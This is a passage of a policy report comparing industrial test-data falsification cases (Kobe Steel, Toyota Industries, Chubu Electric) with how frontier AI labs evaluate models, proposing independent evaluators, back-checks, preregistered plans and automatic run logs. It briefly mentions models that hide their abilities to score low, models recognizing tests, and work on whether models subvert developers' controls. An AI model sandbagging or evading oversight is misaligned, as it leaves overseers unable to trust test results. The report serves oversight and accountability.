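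Kobe Steel's equipment made it easy to falsify test results. At some plants the staff who entered results could change them, and at others the quality assurance or manufacturing department could alter them later. Some managers could give themselves permission to make changes. Kobe Steel's *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee's Investigation* (2018) lists this ease as one of three direct causes of the falsification, along with orders beyond the plants' capacity and employees' weakened awareness of the rules.

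Some of Kobe Steel's businesses had separated their checkers and others had not, which allows a comparison that most of the other investigations do not. The iron and steel business and the welding business already followed the federation's guidelines. The welding business had no known cases of misconduct. In iron and steel, Kobe Steel attributed every case but one to individuals, with no sign of orders from above or help from other departments. In aluminum and copper, the misconduct at all seven affected sites in Japan had lasted more than five years and involved either several departments or instructions from supervisors.

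This is weak evidence that independent checkers prevent a shortcut from spreading. The iron and steel business had strengthened its audits after the 2016 scandal, so some of the separation may have come after the misconduct. The electric power business had no known cases even though it had no quality assurance department at division level. The businesses also made very different products.

### An internal standard stricter than the customer's

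Some plants, including the Moka plant, which makes aluminum sheet for cans and cars, set internal standards stricter than their customers'. If a customer required a certain strength, the plant would aim somewhat higher so that staff would notice a problem in the process before any bad metal shipped.

The plants then made the internal standard a condition of shipping, so they could not ship metal that met the customer's specification but missed the internal standard. Customers gradually tightened their requirements, and staff came to regard the internal standards for some products as impossible to meet. They changed the test data instead of reviewing the plant's capacity or asking customers to relax a specification. In some cases the customer would have accepted the true figure, so the lie must have seemed harmless. But an inspector who is used to making such changes will find it easier to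 falsify a figure that matters.

AI labs use early warnings of the same kind. Google DeepMind's framework provides for alert thresholds, which a model is meant to reach before it becomes dangerous, and Anthropic named "notable" results for its biology tests. If such a result automatically blocked a release, staff would have a strong reason to explain it away. A lab should treat it as a reason for more testing, and base the release decision on the capability threshold itself. This leaves more to the lab's judgment, so someone other than the product team needs to make those judgments.

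### Interference, reforms and supervision

Kobe Steel designed its self-inspection fairly well. At about 100 sites, staff checked certificates against the raw data, and the plant's testing instructions against customers' specifications. The company kept people who ran tests or approved shipments out of the inspection as far as it could. But staff at an aluminum extrusion plant in Chofu interfered by disobeying the instructions on what to report. The company announced this on October 20, 2017. Six days later, because it had recognized the limits of inspecting itself, it appointed a committee of three outside lawyers.

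In November the company separated quality control from quality assurance at the division's plants and set up a quality assurance department for the whole division. It added a third layer at head office in January 2018. Customers' specifications became the only shipping standard, and plants had to review their capacity before accepting an order. Until the company could automate its testing, a plant head or quality assurance manager compared every certificate with the original data before shipment. Kobe Steel planned to automate about 1,800 testing machines by the end of its 2020 fiscal year.

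At the plants, the new quality assurance sections reported to the general manager. This made them independent of the manufacturing department, but the general manager is also responsible for the plant's output and deliveries. The two higher layers can compensate for this conflict if they look at the data themselves.

A supervision committee of one lawyer and two professors followed the reforms for a year, held 13 meetings and visited three sites. Kobe Steel's *Notice on the Receipt of the Final Opinion* (2019) reports the committee's conclusion that the work was appropriate and on schedule. By then, a head-office department of 30 people had audited all 117 sites on its list. The committee had also advised that a department outside the plants should appraise quality assurance staff. Kobe Steel had given head office authority over these staff members' careers, but it was still building the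 system and planned to start rotating them across the company in the next fiscal year. Their personal independence was one of the least finished parts of the reform when the committee stopped monitoring it.

The committee's praise is better evidence that Kobe Steel carried out its plan than that falsification had stopped. Its members relied largely on the company's explanations and the site visits, and approved nearly every measure in almost identical words. The 117 audits are more direct evidence about falsification, but the company did those itself. A new committee with three outside experts and two executives took over in April 2019.

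The scandal probably cost the company far more than honest testing would have. Bloomberg's *Kobe Steel Chief Quits as Report Finds New Misconduct Cases* (2018) reported that Kobe Steel expected about 10 billion yen in lost sales, compensation and legal costs. That is close to the division's recurring profit for a year. KSL's *Kobe Steel chief steps down over massive fake data scandal* reported that the chief executive stepped down and other directors took temporary pay cuts of 10 to 50 percent.

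### The Gujarat experiment

Kobe Steel changed its structure, equipment, standards and training together, so nobody can say how much the separation contributed. An experiment in India gives much better evidence about what happens when checkers no longer depend on the people they check.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay the auditors, who risked losing a client if they reported a violation. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

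Researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years, while the other 240 continued as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose, and the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Soon after the audits, independent technicians visited some of the plants and repeated a sample of the measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers made similar independent measurements at plants under the old rules, so they knew what an honest auditor would have found there.

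Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking a limit. The plants they audited responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

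Some auditors worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more honestly when the plant had not hired them, so the result can't be explained by dishonest people choosing the job. The experiment introduced the new rules together, so it does not show which mattered most. The plants' response also depended on a regulator that could punish them, and an AI lab might react differently to an honest report that has no legal consequences.

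### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

Central payment would be the easiest rule to copy. Labs could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a body that no lab controls could use it to pay evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. In the same announcement, it called pooled or government funding a better arrangement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

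Random assignment would be harder because few organizations can test an advanced model, and they specialize in different risks. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure chimney smoke. In a lottery among two or three candidates, each would expect to work with the same lab again soon, so they would still worry about keeping its goodwill. The fund could still choose the evaluator, which would at least take the choice away from the lab.

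Back-checks may work even better for AI than for pollution, because a lab can keep an exact copy of the model it tested, while nobody can measure yesterday's smoke again. If a second team repeats a random 20 percent of the results, it has a 20 percent chance of repeating any single misreported result. If an evaluator misreports five results, the chance that the team repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent, and for ten it is about 89 percent. Random checks therefore deter habitual falsification much better than a single lie about the result that matters most. The second team should always repeat the few tests on which the release depends, and choose the rest at random.

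Accuracy pay would have to change for AI tests because nobody knows a model's true maximum ability, whereas the Indian technicians could compare an auditor's reading with a true one. If the second team gets a higher score, the first team's test was too weak, but if the scores match, both teams may have missed the same ability. The fund could pay the second team a bonus for legitimately beating the first team's score. This would reward thorough elicitation, which a lab in a hurry to release has little reason to want.

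### Testers and decision-makers inside the labs

Most dangerous capability evaluations still happen inside the labs, and published documents give only an outline of who reports to whom.

At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team does much of the capability testing. By 2025 it belonged to the company's policy division, which gave it some distance from the researchers who train the models. Under the October 2024 policy, the chief executive shared the release decision with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. Kaplan understood the models well, but he was also partly responsible for the research that had made them capable.

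Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company's own technical staff run the tests. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees, appointed by the company's leadership, reviews their reports and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. A board committee that can delay a release oversees the process. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University rather than a company executive.

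Google has described the clearest separation between the staff who build a model and the staff who test it. According to its technical reports on the Gemini models, a group outside the development team runs "assurance evaluations" before release. This group hides its test questions from the developers and gives them only general findings, so the developers cannot train the model to pass. Councils of Google executives then review the evidence. The testers, the developers and these executives all still work for the same company.

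All three arrangements are better than the one at Kobe Steel's plants, where nobody outside the plant routinely looked at the data. But in each, the testers ultimately report to people who are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Labs commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so testers may gain from a successful release no matter who manages them. Anthropic says that an outside evaluator should not own equity in the company it evaluates, a requirement that many of a lab's own testers would not meet.

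A lab can adopt the Kobe Steel committee's advice on appraisals, although it cannot make its employees fully independent. The head of testing could report to a committee of outside directors, who alone would set that person's pay and decide whether to dismiss them. The head of testing would appraise the other testers, without advice from anyone responsible for the launch. The directors should also receive the testers' conclusions in the testers' own words, before executives summarize them. Outside directors are busy and may understand little of a virology test, so they could easily approve whatever the chief executive recommends. They would find this harder with a written objection in front of them.

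### Embedded evaluators in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators typically received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before the public can use it. The risk also depends partly on the company's own monitoring, which outsiders cannot see. The paper adds that models may recognize when they are being tested.

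In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's o3, had started work. The team's six members have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including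 Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce builds tools for studying AI behavior, and Goodfire analyzes the inner workings of models. OpenAI can redact confidential information from all four evaluators' publications and ask them to delay publishing.

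| Evaluator and lab | Length or size | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Its own risk assessments, after any redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, including the limits on its work |
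| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Its own findings, within OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its own findings, within OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | An initial pilot | The insides of models during training | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

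The four OpenAI assessments concern alignment and safeguards, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend and whether they would catch it if it did not. None of them directly retests how much a model could help someone make a weapon. They still matter for such tests, because a model that hides its abilities will get a misleadingly low score. But an evaluator could complete any of the four without learning whether OpenAI's biology testers had tried hard enough.

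Critics complained that OpenAI had promised more than it delivered. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the project and praised the choice of evaluators, but agreed that it did not meet the pledge. OpenAI gives each team the access it considers necessary for the agreed assessment, which can include source code, training data, unreleased versions and conversations with researchers. These limits make leaks less likely, but an evaluator who finds something odd outside the agreed subject may have no right to follow it up.

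Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but the pressures in this report's cases, such as a manager's hint that a test had better go well, often leave no written record. Employees may also hesitate to speak, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers a month earlier for what it called a breach of trust. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such provisions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

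### Redactions in practice

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tested these rights. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep other developers from using the information to catch up. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

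Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a lab speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, allowed several interpretations, and no other expert can see that evidence. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator read the unredacted report and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

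Access to a company's private report, even with redactions, can reveal misleading emphasis in the public version. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. The private version of the same report included a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, because the company also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it was the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions, and no outsider could have known this without seeing the private version.

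Outside review has influenced what Anthropic publishes. METR reviewed the section on AI doing research on its own in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the finding about the model's capabilities rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text as its updated review anticipated. METR also published both versions of its review and the differences between them.

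### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no power over Anthropic that the company cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many evaluators with such ties.

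The complaint about power is hard to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Even with that authority, examiners can lose their independence. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that examiners had often become too deferential to the banks where they were stationed. METR's staff have less power than those examiners and the same friendly daily contact with the company they assess.

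The social ties are a weaker objection than they look, because few people understand these models and most know one another. Excluding everyone with a friend at a lab would leave only evaluators who could not tell a good test from a bad one. METR's published criticism also counts in its favor, although a friendly evaluator might criticize small points and go easy on large ones. A sensible compromise would be to exclude people with close personal or financial ties to the team they assess, require the rest to disclose their ties, and move evaluators to another lab every year or two.

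Payment matters more, because a lab can use it to influence an evaluator without making an explicit demand. METR has traditionally refused payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Accenture depends on Anthropic for its fee. Goodfire has a different potential conflict. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its pilot looks more like contract work than an outside check. A lab can reasonably buy such help if it doesn't count the work as independent evaluation. AI evaluators with only a few possible customers could easily become as eager to keep those customers as the testing bodies in the Grenfell case were to keep theirs.

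### Proposals for auditing standards

Financial auditors follow detailed rules on evidence and conflicts of interest. AI evaluators have no accepted equivalent, although several groups proposed one in 2025 and 2026.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's system for managing AI. These auditors can confirm that a lab has a procedure for testing models, but determining whether a particular model can help make a weapon requires different skills. Under Europe's code of practice, published the same month, developers should use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own for the gravest risks, unless a model closely resembles one already found safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator.

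Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and openness in outside evaluations. A month later Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest level, auditors work for a limited period and rely on the company for much of the evidence. At the highest, they verify the company's conduct continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. With these levels, readers could distinguish a brief look from a thorough investigation, since both can be called audits.

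A good audit requires more than access. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat. Repeatable tests would also allow back-checks like those in the Gujarat experiment. That experiment suggests that anyone writing a standard should settle early who chooses and pays the evaluator, because an auditor with excellent access and a detailed rulebook may still hesitate to displease its only client.

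A premature standard could do harm if labs treat it as a complete list of their obligations to the public. Testing methods change with each generation of models, so a standard should be stricter about independence, records and disclosure than about particular tests.

### The cost in expertise and speed

Separation has drawbacks, as even people who favor it acknowledge. At Daihatsu, one department had run many of the crash tests and had also written the certificates. In June 2023, the company moved its certification office from the development division to a new quality division. Daihatsu's third-party committee thought this would make certification more objective, but worried that the office would lose touch with the engineers and become less able to advise them on the rules. It recommended staffing the office with people who knew the development work well and could talk to those doing it.

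Daihatsu also split the department that both developed and evaluated a car's performance. The committee feared that the two halves would be separate in name only and would keep helping each other get cars through certification. It advised separate reporting lines, separate workplaces and continued monitoring. This worry conflicts with the earlier one, because the more easily testers and engineers cooperate, the more easily they can agree to overlook a problem.

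An AI lab can reduce the conflict of interest by having developers advise the testers but leaving decisions about the tests to the testers. The people who trained a model often know best how to get good work out of it, so a tester who never speaks to them may score the model too low. Developers should explain the model, suggest prompts and tools, and help repair broken tests. The testers should choose the tests, decide when they have tried hard enough, score the answers, write the conclusions, and record what help they received. A developer who wants a quick release might hold back the best prompt. To detect this, the testers can compare their setup with the one the lab used for its product announcements.

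Embedding outside evaluators in a lab saves time. If an outside team needs two weeks to learn the lab's tools and arrives afresh for each of four releases a year, it spends eight weeks learning them, while a team that stays needs only about two. An embedded team can also begin while the model is still in training, which leaves less work for the end. But evaluators who become familiar with a lab may also become more forgiving. To guard against this, a second team that is unfamiliar with the lab could repeat only the decisive tests, which would preserve most of the speed.

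Moving staff between development and testing raises a similar difficulty. Kobe Steel said that moving staff between manufacturing and quality jobs had weakened its checks, while Daihatsu's committee recommended rotating staff between development and the new quality division. They can both be right, since an engineer who becomes a tester brings useful knowledge but should not check work that they or their recent colleagues did. Testers who expect to return soon to a product team also have a reason to please it. A lab could let its staff move in both directions but require a gap, perhaps a year, before they test a former team's model or join a team whose model they have tested. OpenAI's terms for its embedded evaluators also include cooling-off periods.

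## Keeping and reporting results that cannot be quietly changed

Even when an independent tester takes an honest measurement, someone else can alter, replace or drop it before it reaches a regulator. This happened repeatedly at Toyota Industries, which makes forklifts and their engines. Its investigators traced readings from the test bench to the application and found changes at nearly every stage.

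### Toyota Industries' engine tests

A forklift engine usually pollutes more as it ages, and in October 2006 Japan began to require makers to measure by how much. Toyota Industries' special investigation committee (2024) describes the method in the summary of its report. The company runs an engine for thousands of hours, measures the exhaust at set intervals, and calculates a deterioration value, the expected rise in each pollutant. Official examiners later watch a test of the engine's initial emissions. The engine passes if

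initial emissions + deterioration value ≤ legal limit.

The examiners witness only the first measurement and take the deterioration value from the company. Japan also accepts a value from an earlier American or European application, so one false figure can support approvals in several countries.

The company planned to begin producing the 1KD, a three-liter diesel, for the American market in May 2014, but an executive vice president asked for May 2013, and in February 2011 the company agreed. The heads of the development office thought the new date unrealistic but did not ask the forklift division to move it, because they expected a refusal.

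The first endurance run began in January 2012. Engineers took readings up to 2,700 hours and projected that soot would exceed the company's target at 8,000 hours. They blamed sludge in a fuel injector, fitted an improved one and started a second run in December. During that run, a cooler for recirculated exhaust lost efficiency and a measuring instrument failed.

Around April 2013, the manager in charge decided that the second run was unusable too, and emailed the office head to ask what to do. The office head deliberately did not reply, later explaining that meeting the production date would require breaking a rule and that it seemed unwise to order that in writing. The manager then estimated what the first run would have shown without the sludge and calculated the figure from those estimates. The office head checked the figure, and the company then sent it to the US Environmental Protection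 Agency (EPA). The 2014 application in Japan used the same data.

The transport ministry's panel found no carmaker where managers had initiated the cheating. Toyota Industries' committee found many cases where office heads had ordered or tolerated cheating, but none that anyone had reported to the department head above them.

On another engine, the 1FS, nitrogen oxides rose sharply late in the endurance run, and the combined total of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons exceeded the limit. Staff suspected a broken catalyst, fitted a new one and continued the run. They still needed an acceptable reading for that stage, so they used one from a separate check, for which colleagues had mounted the catalyst on a different engine after an emergency stop. On the 2009 version of the 4Y engine, a tester replaced an oxygen sensor with one from the favorable end of the normal manufacturing range. Staff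 also replaced two sets of readings with figures from other tests, probably because the real readings implied too much carbon monoxide.

For the 1FZ, planners counted back from a production start in October 2007 and scheduled the endurance test to begin around September 2006, but they did not plan to design the prototype until October. Staff therefore tested a car engine of the same name, with different pistons, spark plugs and camshaft. None of the staff or managers involved had seen a problem with the schedule.

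The control software was the most common problem. An engine's software controls settings such as how much fuel it injects and how much exhaust it recirculates, and the law requires the tested engine to perform like the production one. The company's test benches could not reproduce the prescribed driving cycle with the production software, so staff wrote special versions for the tests rather than updating the benches, as the company did in 2019. Once staff were used to a separate test version, they could also use it to get a better result. When the small 1ZS diesel produced more soot than expected, staff changed the exhaust recirculation setting in the software for the witnessed test so the engine would pass.

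Some of the changes were cosmetic. In tests of a 2016 engine for construction machines, two soot readings at 1,500 hours were far apart. A tester moved them closer together, without changing their average, to make the engine look more consistent. The manager noticed and had the tester use the true readings in an internal presentation, but the tester left the altered ones in the spreadsheet and later handed it to a successor, who used them in the application. The committee thought that years of small changes like this had made staff more willing to make serious ones.

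Most of Daihatsu's cars met the standards when the ministry rechecked them, but several of these engines did not. Toyota Industries repeated the endurance tests and found that the 1KD exceeded the soot limit after 500 hours in one type of test, and the 1ZS after 2,000. It stopped shipping the affected forklifts in March 2023 and recalled them in April.

### Where each change entered the records

The changes occurred at different points between the choice of engine and the final application, so no single check would have caught them all.

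| What staff did | Point in the chain | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested a car engine instead of the forklift engine (1FZ) | Choice of test engine | Compare its parts with the production drawings |
| Used special control software (1KD, 1ZS and others) | Test setup | Compare the software file with the production version |
| Replaced a catalyst or sensor during the run (1FS, 4Y) | Endurance run | Record part numbers at every measurement |
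| Used a reading from another test (1FS, 4Y) | Test report | Match each figure to the instrument's own record |
| Moved two readings closer together (2016 construction engine) | Spreadsheet | Recalculate from the original readings |
| Used estimates instead of measurements (1KD) | Calculation | Ask for the readings behind the figure |
| Left out data it had declared invalid (2020 construction engine) | Application | Compare the list of runs with the runs submitted |

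Most of these checks require patience and access more than expertise. The company's inspections of finished engines were no substitute for them, because the inspections relied on the same false figures. Inspectors set the pass mark by subtracting the deterioration value from the limit, so a deterioration value that was too low made the pass mark too lenient. They also ran the 1KD at 2,200 revolutions per minute instead of about 2,500, which reduced the soot, and tested the 1ZS with the altered recirculation setting. The development group had supplied the inspectors' software, and nobody in quality assurance understood its settings well enough to question them.

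The discovery began in late 2020, when the EPA asked about the data behind a routine application for the following year, according to the committee's full report. While preparing its answer, the company began to doubt its own endurance tests. Its audit department had checked for the risk of certification fraud in 2016, after a scandal at another company, but had not recognized it in the engine division.

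Toyota Industries' committee recommended systems that record data automatically and prevent tampering. Because these are expensive, it advised the company to work out where fraud was most likely and start there. Automatic recording would have preserved the original soot readings in the 2016 case. It would not have helped with the 1FZ, because the system would have accurately recorded data from the wrong engine.

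### Earthquake data for the Hamaoka nuclear plant

A firm can also mislead a regulator using only genuine results, by choosing the convenient ones and misdescribing how it chose them. Chubu Electric, Japan's third-largest utility, did this when it applied to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake.

Chubu had to calculate the strongest shaking the plant might undergo. One method simulates an earthquake with random variations, so each run produces a slightly different seismic wave. Chubu told the Nuclear Regulation Authority that for each scenario it generated 20 random waves and chose the one closest to their average as the representative.

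Chubu actually used two other methods. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026), written for an anti-nuclear group, describes them using Chubu's own March 2026 report. In the first, staff kept generating sets of 20 waves until they got a representative wave they liked. In the second, they chose the wave first and then selected 19 others whose average would make it the representative. Chubu dated the first method to about 2012 or earlier. It said the second began after the regulator asked for a more severe assumption about a nearby fault in May 2018.

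NEI Magazine reported that the regulator's staff found Chubu had asked a contractor to choose from more than 1,000 waves, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. A thousand waves make 50 sets of 20. If one set in 50 gives a result as mild as the company wants, the chance of finding at least one among 50 is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. With 30,000 waves, or 1,500 sets, the chance of finding a result that occurs once in 500 sets is about 95 percent. Chubu's true odds are unknown, but a company that can draw this many sets will usually get the result it wants.

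A committee of outside lawyers reported in September 2026 that at least 208 of the 225 assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other improper practices, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that too few records survived to judge the other 17. The pressure on staff was similar to that in the car industry. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review.

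It is less clear how far Chubu understated the danger. In September 2023 the regulator had accepted a maximum acceleration of 1,200 gal, and Kamisawa guesses that staff were trying not to exceed that figure by much. Chubu Electric said in its March 2026 summary of its report that it could not confirm how the practice had affected its choice of waves. In September 2026 it decided to withdraw both applications (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026).

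Recalculating the result from the 20 submitted waves would not have exposed the second method, because the representative wave was close to their average. A reviewer would have needed a list of every wave the contractor had generated. Alternatively, Chubu and the regulator could have agreed in advance on the starting numbers for the random generator, so that anyone could produce the same 20 waves. In November 2026 the regulator rejected a lawmaker's call to run its own analysis as a cross-check, according to the Communist Party newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* (2026).

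NEI Magazine reported that Chubu also collected and rewrote data for 69 of the 225 assessments after the regulator began asking questions in May 2025. Dated copies held by someone outside the company would have made this much harder.

### Two true scores for one model

An AI lab can get a convenient result in a similar way by choosing how many attempts to count. Suppose it gives a model 100 hacking tasks and has decided that solving half of them would require stronger safeguards. The model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts at each task, so with one attempt per task it will score about 5 percent. If it gets 20 independent attempts per task and needs only one success, its chance of solving each task is 1 − 0.95^20, so it will score about 64 percent. The lab could accurately report either score, but only the second would require stronger safeguards.

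A reader cannot calculate a model's score with 20 attempts per task from its score with one attempt without knowing how the successes are spread across the tasks. A model that always solves five of the 100 tasks and never solves the rest scores 5 percent with either one attempt or 20. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts at half the tasks, and never at the other half, scores 5 percent with one attempt and about 44 percent with 20. A lab should therefore publish the number of successes and attempts for each task, not just an average.

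Which score matters more depends on the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, so allowing 20 attempts is a realistic test. A novice following instructions for a biological weapon may need weeks to discover that they are wrong, and may be unable to pick the one good answer out of 20. In that case, the score from a single attempt better reflects the real danger, unless the model can check its own answers.

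A lab can also keep the number of attempts the same but repeat the test and choose which result to publish. If the first model gets one attempt at each of 40 tasks, it will solve two on average, but it has a 13 percent chance of solving none. A lab that runs this test five times has about an even chance of getting at least one zero. If it publishes only the lowest result, it does what Chubu did with its first method.

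### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Selective reporting of high scores caused a dispute in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the organizers turn the votes into scores. Developers want a high score in this ranking, although a low one suits them on a threshold test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized an AI leaderboard for letting some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best. In the study's simulation, testing 20 versions raised a developer's best score by about 50 points. The researchers reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 that April. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

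The organizers replied that any developer could submit more models, and that it was not unfair if some chose to. Ion Stoica, a co-founder, said the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. Armand Joulin, a Google DeepMind researcher, disputed the study's count of Google's private tests.

Both sides are partly right, because the best of 20 scores reflects both quality and luck. A developer that picks the version people like most may be offering a better product. But even if all 20 versions were equally good and their scores varied at random in a normal distribution, the highest would average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. New votes after publication should gradually remove the effect of luck. Until then, readers need to know how many versions the developer tried.

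Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned, though not prominently, that the high-scoring model was experimental. The organizers said the company should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. The case resembles Toyota Industries' use of special test software, except that Meta disclosed the difference. For a safety test, a lab should state exactly which version it tested and how that version differs from the released one.

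### Late and incomplete reports

Google's three-week delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not unusual in 2025. OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, to paying users at the start of February and published the system card on February 25. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its model card about six weeks later. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That may well have been true, but people were already using the model and nobody outside the company could check the results.

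When a lab reports late, outsiders can't tell whether it reached its safety conclusion before the release or worked out a justification afterward. The delay alone doesn't mean that the lab tested late or found something alarming.

Reviews in 2025 found larger gaps. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, assessed seven leading developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A month earlier Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had reviewed those three companies' reports and argued that they mostly failed to support the companies' claims. The companies often published high scores by their models in biology and hacking without explaining why these results still indicated safety. He also thought the companies made too little effort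 to bring out their models' abilities, and disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how far the tests understated those abilities.

The second complaint is harder to settle than the first. Anyone can see that a report lacks an explanation, but an outsider who suspects weak elicitation usually has to guess what a better test would have found. The analysts who questioned Anthropic's RNA test of Mythos 5.1 in 2026 had more information, because the company had published the limits on the model's attempts, time and tokens.

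McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. A lab that follows it explains what threat a test addresses, how the test works, how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability, how people performed and how the results support the conclusion. This gives readers much more to examine. But the lab still chooses what to report, so readers need another way to find out about tests it left out.

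### Recording the plan and every run

The record should begin before the first test. A lab can write a test plan that states the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the time and token limits, the tools, the scoring method and the grounds for declaring a run invalid. It then computes a hash of the plan, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the plan changes. Before testing, the lab publishes the hash or gives it to an outside evaluator. The lab can later prove that it has not changed the plan, without having revealed it in advance.

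Registering a test plan in advance prevents a lab from choosing the number of attempts after seeing the scores. It doesn't prevent the lab from planning a weak test, so someone outside the product team should approve the elicitation effort. A dishonest lab could also register ten plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so labs should number their plans and eventually account for all of them.

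Software should then log every run automatically, including those that crash or that someone stops early. The log needs to include the hash of the model file, the full prompts and answers, the tools, the settings and the score. Inspect, a free testing program from Britain's AI Security Institute, already produces such logs by default. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since a million tokens of English text take up about four megabytes, so ten thousand runs of that length would need about 40 gigabytes. An AI lab's tests already run on computers, so the lab would not have to fit new equipment to log them, as Toyota Industries would have had to do with its test benches.

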